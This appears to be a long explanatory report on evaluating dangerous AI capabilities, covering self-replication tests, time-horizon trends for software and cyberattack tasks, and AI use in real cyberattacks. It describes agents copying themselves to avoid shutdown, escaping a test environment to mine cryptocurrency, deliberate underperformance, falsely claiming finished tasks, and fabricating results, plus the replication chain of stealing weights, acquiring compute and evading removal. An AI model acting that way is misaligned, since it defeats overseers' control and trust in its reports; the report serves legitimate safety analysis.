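In a post for METR (2026), one of the Active Site trial's authors writes that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that developers launched four leading models while it was running. The author proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quick tests that companies run on each new model are still a good guide, and notes that most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is cheap.

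A repeat would need to be larger as well as more recent. If better advice doubled the number of people who finished all three tasks with AI, from four to eight, and five again finished without it, the difference would still not be statistically significant in a trial of the same size.

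## Tests of self-replication

Self-replication is the ability of an AI system to make working copies of itself. Amodei included it in his 2024 description of ASL-4. It needs no human user, so researchers can test it without recruiting volunteers. They give a model a computer and a task, then check what is running when the model finishes.

The published results seem to contradict each other because two teams used the word "self-replication" for different things. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two fairly modest models had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. In 2025, AISI tested stronger models and found that they could not yet do everything replication requires.

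### What counts as replicating

An AI agent consists of a model's weights, which are very large files, and a program that lets the model use tools. The weakest claim about self-replication is that a model copied some of these files. Ordinary software can also copy files, and the copies do nothing until something runs them.

Running a working copy is harder because it takes a powerful enough computer, the right software, and both parts of the agent working together. A much stronger claim is that the copies would survive while people tried to get rid of them. They would have to keep finding or paying for computers, escape notice, and multiply faster than defenders removed them. Forecasts of AI populations beyond human control depend on this ability to survive, and none of the tests described here measures it from start to finish.

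*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scales from 0 to 5. One describes how far a copy travels, from the same folder to whole networks. The other describes how well it persists, from a copy that stops when its parent stops to one that is extremely hard to remove. The scales help in interpreting headlines, because a claim that "AI can replicate" could refer to any level on either scale.

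The accompanying test is less useful. Eight models passed 26 of 40 attempts, but no task goes above level 2 on either scale, so the test does not cover the higher levels that worry people. Each test environment had only about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for a leading model's weights, so the models were copying the agent program and not themselves.

The test's overall score is also easy to misread, since it rewards speed and economy as well as success. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but came last with 7.58 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for first with 52.76.

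### The "red line" papers

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) required more than file copying. The copy had to be running, separate from the original, and able to do the same things. They gave each of two open-weight models ten trials with the instruction to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded nine times and Meta's Llama 3.1 five times.

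The experiment used open-weight models because a copied agent that depended on a closed model would stop working when the company switched off its servers. To replicate in this sense, a closed model would first have to obtain its own weights, which the experiment did not test.

Critics objected that the task was too easy to be called a "red line". The agent started in a folder that contained everything it needed, and the copy ran on the same machine. Nobody tried to stop the agent, and it did not have to earn money or find a computer. One commenter pointed out that an ordinary computer virus with a language model inside it would also count as self-replicating AI.

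In Pan and colleagues' tests, some runs took more than 30 steps, and the agents had to notice and fix problems along the way. They sometimes failed. One agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down the server running its own model, which ended the attempt. In other failed runs, Llama started a dummy program in place of the copy's model. An earlier version of the experiment also worked across two machines on a local network. The models could therefore do a fairly long technical job, but one much smaller than escaping human control.

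Each model also had only ten trials, so Llama's five successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%, and the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), addressed some of these concerns. It tested whether 32 systems could copy themselves to a separate environment that lacked some of the necessary software. Eleven succeeded. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

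The lowest success rate among these was one trial in ten. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's definition requires a model to succeed usually, so that model would not have the capability under their definition. The looser standard makes some sense for replication, though, because an unmonitored agent can try again and needs to succeed only once to leave a copy behind.

Pan and colleagues say their results challenge OpenAI and Google DeepMind's reports of minimal risk from stronger models. They attribute the difference partly to elicitation, since their agent program made the model plan three steps ahead and review what it had learned. That may have helped, but the companies scored their models on a range of component skills, so a model could score low and still be able to copy a folder and start it.

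### Splitting the ability into parts

AISI's *RepliBench* is the most careful attempt to test what replication outside a laboratory would take. It divides the ability into four parts:

- Obtaining weights: getting the model's own files out of a controlled environment.
- Replicating onto compute: getting a copy to run on a new computer.
- Obtaining resources: acquiring the money or computing power to run copies.
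- Persistence: keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control for long periods.

The benchmark has 20 families of tasks across these parts. The text of AISI's web summary gives 65 individual tasks and seven tested models, though a caption on the same page gives 86 tasks. The paper, *RepliBench*, gives 86 tasks and five models. The main results are the same in both. The best model, which the paper identifies as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 at the hardest setting.

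Those scores are measured as pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that completes a task only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.93¹⁰), so it would pass the 50% mark. Pass@10 is a reasonable way to look for early signs of an ability, but these scores do not mean that the model could do most of the tasks reliably.

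Models did best on tasks with a clear interface, such as a cloud provider's website. They had more trouble keeping copies running for long periods and getting model weights past realistic security. They failed completely at the identity checks that financial services use, though AISI expected newer models to improve on these soon.

According to AISI, a model that fails some of the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that passes them all might still fail to combine them. The first conclusion assumes that every task on the list is necessary. A system that took over other people's computers would not need to pay for any, so it could skip the identity checks. A human accomplice could also do any step the model could not.

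AISI later reported that, on 11 of the 20 task families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. These figures are averages over repeated attempts, a stricter measure than pass@10, so the 60% is more impressive than the earlier "over 50%". But models were still weakest at the later stages, running on new computers and staying there, and a model that averages 60% can still fail nearly every time at one stage.

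### Why a whole chain can appear suddenly

Suppose a task has four steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. The chance of completing the task is then the product of the chances for each step. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, the whole task succeeds 13% of the time (0.6⁴). At 90% per step, it succeeds 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

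| Chance of success at each step | All four steps, one try each | All four steps, up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 59% |
| 60% | 13% | 77% |
| 80% | 41% | 97% |
| 90% | 66% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 81% | Over 99% |

As the reliability of each step rose from 60% to 90%, the whole task became five times as likely to succeed. Someone who tested only the whole task would see a long period of near-total failure and then a rapid rise, while someone who tested the steps would see steady improvement throughout. This is a good reason to test the steps, since their results can give early warning of success at the whole task.

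In practice, the steps are rarely independent. They may all rely on one skill, such as noticing an error message and working out what it means, so a model will tend to pass all of them or fail all of them. In the extreme case, where passing one step guarantees passing the rest, four steps at 60% give 60% overall instead of 13%. The ability to complete the whole chain then appears earlier and less suddenly than it would if the steps were independent.

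Independence between steps can also fail in the other direction. A sloppy but passable result at the first step may make the second harder, whereas a component test starts every step from a clean state. Defenders can link steps in the same way, since an alarm at one step can make all the later steps fail.

Defenders also limit retries, which matter more than the factors above. An agent that succeeds at each step only 60% of the time still finishes the chain 77% of the time if it gets three tries per step (last column of the table). In a test with no defenders, a failed attempt only delays the agent. On a well-monitored network, defenders might stop it after its first failure.

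### Palisade Research's experiment

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, reported that AI agents had broken into computers and installed working copies of a model on them. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the success rate rose from about 5% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6.

If the task were a chain of four equal and independent steps, a sixteenfold rise in the overall success rate would mean that success on each step rose from about 47% to 95%. The underlying skills may therefore have only roughly doubled in reliability, which is still fast for a single year.

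The 81% is the best result in the study and not typical of AI models in spring 2026. Min's *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* reports 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 33% for a small version of Alibaba's Qwen, and 19% for a larger Qwen model.

The conditions also strongly favoured the agents. The researchers had planted security flaws in the target computers, which nobody was defending, told the agents to replicate, and told them which machines to attack.

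The best result, Opus 4.6's 81% success rate, was not quite self-replication. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead, and only the Qwen models copied themselves. Opus 4.6 was therefore spreading a weaker model. Once a Qwen copy took over the next attack, the relevant success rate would be Qwen's 19% or 33% rather than 81%.

Palisade also built a simulator, in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as easy as those in the test, and Palisade calls the figure an upper limit.

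Outside specialists mostly accepted the experiment but disputed its importance. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, describing the test environments as "like soft jelly in many cases". He expected much less alarming results on a business network with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks the world is quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

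Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the mechanism would be familiar to anyone who has studied malware. He thought criminals using AI agents to speed up ordinary attacks were a more pressing problem than a model loose on the internet. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who heads innovation at a business school, called the system "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself), but he thought the speed of improvement was new.

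O'Reilly's objection is the strongest, because the experiment did not measure what happens when someone is watching. Repeating it with ordinary monitoring would show how much this reduces the 81% figure. Without that test, the result is good evidence that agents have become much better at the task, but poor evidence of how they would do against a defended company.

### The size of the model

Experts also told Live Science that leading models are too big to spread unnoticed, since moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. Watkins added that a model as powerful as Mythos currently needs too much computing power to replicate this way. This is a good argument about the largest models but a weaker one about small models. In Palisade's test, the small Qwen model matched GPT-5.4 while running on a single high-end graphics processor.

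In October, Anthropic, which no longer treats self-replication as a separate threshold, examined whether small models could self-replicate. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests.

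The chain example would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not show whether the small models' errors were independent or whether each mistake made the next more likely. The difference affects any forecast, because modest improvements at each step would soon be enough if the errors are independent. If one error leads to another, the models may also need to get better at noticing their mistakes.

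Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. They had in mind copies running on cheap internet-connected household devices, which have no central point where someone could switch the copies off. They expected these copies to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. At one doubling every three days, one copy would become about ten in ten days, whereas in Palisade's simulator the number of copies would pass ten in about three hours.

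Press coverage changed Zhou and Freeman's forecast. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters story, reports that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. Zhou and Freeman predicted that a small model would match a larger one on simplified tests by then. The same story explains that the researchers had removed some security steps from these tests. A small model could therefore pass them in December and still be unable to spread between real devices, so anyone scoring the forecast in January should use the original wording.

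### Replication that nobody requested

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers told the models to replicate, so the results show whether models can replicate (capability) but not whether they would do so without instructions (propensity).

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI system copying itself across the internet on its own initiative. AISI had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts in the models it covered, which run to October 2025. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking into a system, breaking out of one, escaping fully, and infiltrating an organisation as an insider. The first two have happened, and Sourbut's main example is the Hugging Face attack. Sourbut writes that the other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

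Live Science describes a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without instructions or permission. This is closer to the part of RepliBench that covers obtaining resources than to replication.

The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring. Clumsy attempts would probably come to light, since they would leave traces and someone would have a reason to report them. A copy that was good at avoiding notice would be much less likely to be publicly reported.

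Several research teams have tested whether a model will replicate without being told to. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on another task copied itself after finding signs that people intended to shut it down. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes tests of how an agent with the realistic job of running an online service reacts to heavy demand or a shortage of resources. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents on similar jobs, some under threat of termination, and concluded that the risk of self-replication was widespread.

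Self-replication under heavy demand is weak evidence of dangerous intentions. A competent human administrator would often start more copies of an overloaded program, and the software in such systems exists partly for that purpose. An agent that does the same may only be carrying out its task, though it could still start far more copies than anyone wanted. Copying itself to avoid termination is more worrying, because the agent is then working against its operators' intentions.

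Even those cases come from scenarios that researchers designed to make replication an obvious option. They show that models sometimes take that option, but not how often it would arise in ordinary use. AISI nevertheless drew a fairly strong conclusion in 2025 from similar experiments, in which models tried to disable oversight or remove their own weights. It suggested that the main barrier to escape may be a lack of capability rather than a lack of motivation. If so, rising capability scores matter more than the absence of known cases.

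### Whether models fail on purpose

A low score on a replication test could also mean that the model deliberately underperformed. AISI confirmed that models can underperform subtly when instructed to. Even open-weight models several generations behind the leading models could do this.

An automated monitor searched more than 2,700 transcripts from AISI's past tests and detected no unprompted reasoning by models about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, models identified the situation as a test and behaved differently.

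The RepliBench runs included behaviour that is harder to classify. Some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything. Others noticed that the environment was a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. An open refusal is not sandbagging, because the model is not hiding anything. A false claim to have finished might be deception, or a careless mistake of the kind models also make on harmless tasks.

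AISI's methods for detecting deliberate failure also worked less well in the situations that matter most. A detector that examined a model's internal activity worked well on small models at every level of difficulty, but it was less accurate when a larger model had to carry out a complicated task with tools. This may be because models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks, and deliberate failures are hard to tell from honest mistakes. The search of old transcripts relied on what models wrote, so it could have missed a model that held back without writing about it.

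## Trend lines in software and cyberattack tasks

Most replication tests show whether a model can do one particular job. To forecast when models will manage harder jobs, researchers need a scale for comparing models released over several years. Ordinary benchmarks don't last long enough for this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading ones often saturate within two years of release.

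*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed a longer scale, the time horizon. AISI has since applied the method to cyberattack tasks, which gives forecasters a trend line for an ability that is itself dangerous.

### Estimating a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Time people. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable timings, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
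2. Run the model. An agent with suitable tools attempts each task six times. Software marks the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. Read off the horizon. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has this form:

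p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^b)

Here *L* is the task's length in human time, *H* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is H / 4^(1/b). For a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours, the 80% horizon is 1 hour if *b* is 1 and 15 minutes if *b* is 0.5.

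A horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A model also does not succeed on half its attempts at every task as long as its 50% horizon, so length is only a rough guide to which tasks it can do. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

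### Doubling times for software

If horizons grow exponentially, the horizon after *t* months is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where *H0* is the horizon at the start and *d* is the doubling time. The formula also works backwards. Understanding AI, a newsletter, puts the horizon of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from early 2019, at about two seconds. GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was about 4,100 times as long, which is 12 doublings in 78 months, or one every 6.5 months.

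Recent progress has been faster than that average. The table includes estimates from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) and from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which recalculated the trend in METR's data. The latest figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news article relaying reporting by The Information. The last column converts each doubling time into growth per year.

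| Source | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Long-run trend to 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| AISI, at 80% success | Late 2024 to spring 2026 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Faisal | Trend in METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

These figures depend partly on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The models had not changed, but the implied annual growth rose from about 10-fold to 17-fold.

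*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives METR's latest results and adds tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Earlier that month, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based that judgement mainly on one machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic, so it is hard to place on the chart.

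### The cyberattack estimate

AISI measures cyber horizons using tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. It mostly reports the 80% horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's, for example, was 16 minutes, which means it would succeed four times in five at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. It then tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both performed well above either trend line. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

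The change from 8 months to 4.7 does not mean that progress sped up by that much over one winter, because the two trends cover different periods. The 8-month trend in AISI's earlier report went back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The earlier report also relied on experts' guesses about how long each task takes, and AISI has since timed people on more than a third of the tasks. AISI had already called 8 months an upper bound, so it thought the true doubling time might be shorter.

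Suppose someone had used these two rates to predict when a model would reach a cyber horizon of 8 hours, starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings (log₂ 30).

- At 8 months per doubling, this takes 39 months.
- At 4.7 months per doubling, it takes 23 months.

Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, so the predicted dates are around the end of 2028 and August 2027.

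By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 had done the same on five of them. Each task takes an expert 8 hours or more. By that May, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5, the slower trend would have put the horizon at 32 minutes and the faster one at 52 minutes.

Passing six tasks is good evidence that Mythos Preview could do more than about 60% of similar tasks, but not that it could do the 80% needed for an 80% horizon of 8 hours. A model that could do only 61% of such tasks would still pass six chosen at random about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Even so, Mythos Preview was far ahead of both predictions.

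### How wrong the lines could be

AISI had human timings for only a few of those six tasks, and a larger sample of long tasks might have been easier or harder for models. The longest task takes 12 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, the fitted curve has no downward slope to show where success drops to 80%, so the time horizon could be almost anywhere above 12 hours. Saturation therefore makes the estimate extremely uncertain rather than causing it to level off.

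METR ran into the same problem in software. It warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In early March, it estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A line from 12 hours to the working week (40 hours) reported in November would give a doubling time of about five months. Starting from 5.3 hours would give about three months, and starting from 66 hours would suggest that models had got worse. A trend therefore needs many models, and AISI's has few. Still, AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model from before Mythos Preview is left out.

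Errors in the human timings have a limited effect on predicted dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in those timings could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because, in the growth formula, if everyone's times are too long by the same factor, *H0* is too high but *d* stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 4.7 months per doubling it would move a predicted date by less than six months, compared with the 16 months caused by using the wrong doubling time in the Sonnet example.

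The reanalysis could not test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR's trend.

Other errors affect the newest models most. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. METR also noted that the results depend more on curve-fitting choices as models approach the limit of what its tasks can measure.

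Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check whether longer tasks are steadily harder for AI. They are, except that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AISI's tasks follow the same pattern, the first part of Sonnet 4.5's jump from 16 minutes to 8 hours was easy. This explains little of the jump, because going from 30 minutes to 8 hours still accounts for four of the 4.9 doublings.

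### Elicitation

AISI measures its horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit caps how much work it can do. AISI keeps the limit low to make old and new models comparable. In its larger tests on simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Without the low limit, models succeed so often on the shorter tests that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. For instance, once AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at the one long task it had not mastered.

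A fixed token limit may also make progress look slower than it is. Recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so the difference between them would probably be larger with a higher limit. Attackers can choose their own limit, and a well-funded group would probably choose a high one.

Better tools can also raise scores. AISI found that in late 2024, the best outside tools raised the average success rate on a test of fixing software problems by almost 40% over the best model with only basic tools. The difference has since narrowed, perhaps because models now need less help or because the test is close to saturation.

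A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one if it is given more time. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in tests by XBOW, a security company, a GPT-5.5 agent given more time often matched or beat Mythos Preview at lower cost. A forecast about "the best model" can therefore miss a danger from the second-best model when it is given more time.

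Versions of a model with the same name can also differ in ability. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development. AISI ran it on two simulated networks, and the table shows how often each model completed the whole simulation.

| Model | Company network | Industrial control system |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
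| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |

According to The Decoder, human experts would need about 20 hours to complete the company network simulation. The later checkpoint succeeded on it twice as often as the earlier one, but with ten attempts each, chance alone would produce a gap that wide more than a third of the time. The later checkpoint also completed the other simulation, which no model had done before, and this makes a real improvement more likely. Anyone who used the first round of tests to resolve a question about whether "Mythos Preview" could complete that simulation would have recorded a "no".

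Both simulations were easier than a real attack because AISI gave the models initial access to the network and nobody was defending it. AISI is building versions with active defences. Until it has results from them, its figures show only what models can do when nobody tries to stop them. The lack of active defences is also the main limitation of Palisade's replication experiment.

### Tidy tasks and real work

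Critics object that time horizons overstate AI's abilities because the tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR accepts much of this argument. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has fully written down. In METR's research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

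Companies have begun to publish internal figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how agents did on its researchers' real tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding jobs for running finished models. Success evidently depends a great deal on the kind of work, which a single time horizon does not show.

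Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those measured on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the leading models of September, Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's real-work horizon, which must then be about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about 9 minutes.

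Part of this gap probably arises because METR's timings are for people who are new to a project, whereas a company's researchers know their own code. A job that takes an insider 12 minutes could easily take a contractor an hour. Naam also had to convert scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's hours, so the longer horizons are estimates rather than measurements.

Naam discusses another possible distortion, which is that some real tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible as described, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% of tasks at every length were impossible, an 80% horizon would not exist. METR avoids most of this problem by using tasks that people have usually completed.

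The OpenAI figures do suggest that task length matters less in real work. If agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon is perhaps 2.5 hours, about 12 times their 80% horizon of 12 minutes. That puts *b*, in the formula for the curve, only a little above 0.5, so success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and agents also fail at many short ones. Missing context or vague requests could cause this pattern, since either can make a ten-minute task fail as easily as a long one.

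Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly reports that none of six models tested on the organisation's own work met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The two models in the title roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but when people graded their work against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. The tasks were research work at one organisation, and its own staff judged the results, so another employer might have ranked the models differently.

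Inconsistency may explain some of the difficulty agents have with long tasks, because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 20 steps without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). These errors matter most when nobody checks the work along the way.

METR has started to test models on tasks that software cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Models designed new AI tests for METR, but its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too, since METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

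The objection applies more to research than to cyberattacks. A computer can check whether a break-in succeeded, because the attacker either has access or does not. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can also check the answers. An attacker may also be content with a tool that fails half the time, as long as failure has little consequence and there are many targets. The 50% horizon is more relevant to such an attacker than the 80% one.

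But attackers also need judgement, and XBOW found the same unevenness within security work when it tested Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that XBOW rated the model "excellent" or "good" at finding flaws, "fair" at working out which threats a system faces, and "mediocre" at judging whether commands were safe. Real attackers also face opponents, while neither OpenAI's research tasks nor AISI's cyber tests include anyone trying to make the agent fail. The gap between tests and real work at OpenAI is therefore a poor guide to the gap in cyberattacks.

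### Extrapolation against judgement

Extending a trend has often beaten expert opinion. It beat the median forecast in the 2022 tournament, and it would probably have helped the panel that forecast METR's 80% horizon in spring 2026. The record horizon was 1.5 hours when that survey opened. Doubling every 4.2 months, it would have reached about 6 hours by the end of the year, well above the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours.

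Trends have also been a useful check on forecasts that were too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that larger training runs might produce a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jump those arguments implied.

In 2026, by contrast, the long-run trend was too low. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In January she made a median forecast of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The horizon reported in November was a working week, or about 40 hours, so her median was also too low, though the result was near her 80th percentile. Her revised guess of more than 100 hours now looks too high, unless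 the year's last models are much better. Understanding AI had also extended the long-run trend in April, and its extrapolation did not reach week-long tasks until 2027.

The old software trend and AISI's 8-month cyber trend both included data from years before reasoning models, when progress was slower. A forecaster who used only recent data would have done better in 2026, but recent data contain fewer models, so one unusual release can distort the trend. AISI's 4.7-month estimate used the recent period and was still far below Mythos Preview's performance. Choosing the right period is a judgement that is easier to make once the results are known.

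A trend can also change because AI speeds up the research that produces it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. If the same happened everywhere, a doubling time of 4.2 months would fall to 2.1. The 3.6 months reported in November is well above that, although a line fitted to several years of models would be slow to reflect a recent change.

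Even a correct trend line does not show when a dangerous capability will arrive, because companies do not define their thresholds in hours. Sarma and colleagues suggest a signal that is easier to convert to hours, which is that governments should reconsider their assumptions once AI can complete several-week software projects without help. If the minimum is two working weeks, or 80 hours, models are one doubling away on METR's tasks and would reach it in March 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling. On OpenAI's real research tasks, where the 50% horizon is perhaps 2.5 hours, they are five doublings away and would reach it in May 2028 at the same rate. It will take longer if Naam is right that horizons for real work are growing more slowly.

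## AI in actual cyberattacks

AISI's cyber tests have no active defenders, and they don't show whether criminals and spies use the same abilities against real targets. Governments have been forecasting such use since at least January 2024. Some of the easiest forecasts to check come from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, because they cover stated periods and use defined levels of likelihood. Checking them requires knowing what attackers have done, and the public evidence on that is patchy.

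### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, but Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

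That percentage depends on what is measured. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The person accounted for at most 14% of the time but made every decision about whether to go ahead.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up results, so the operators had to check its work. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

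Anthropic had unusually good evidence that AI was doing the work, because it could see the requests and they came faster than any person could type. It was less able to judge anything else, since it sees only the use of its own models. It also named no victims, so outsiders cannot confirm the damage. Its motives were mixed. The report is embarrassing for Anthropic because the group had tricked Claude into helping, but it also advertises Claude's abilities, and Anthropic uses it to argue that defenders need Claude. The admission about made-up results makes the report more credible, because Anthropic would have left it out of a pure advertisement.

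### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had described attacks by AI agents. The attackers used software built for security testing, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

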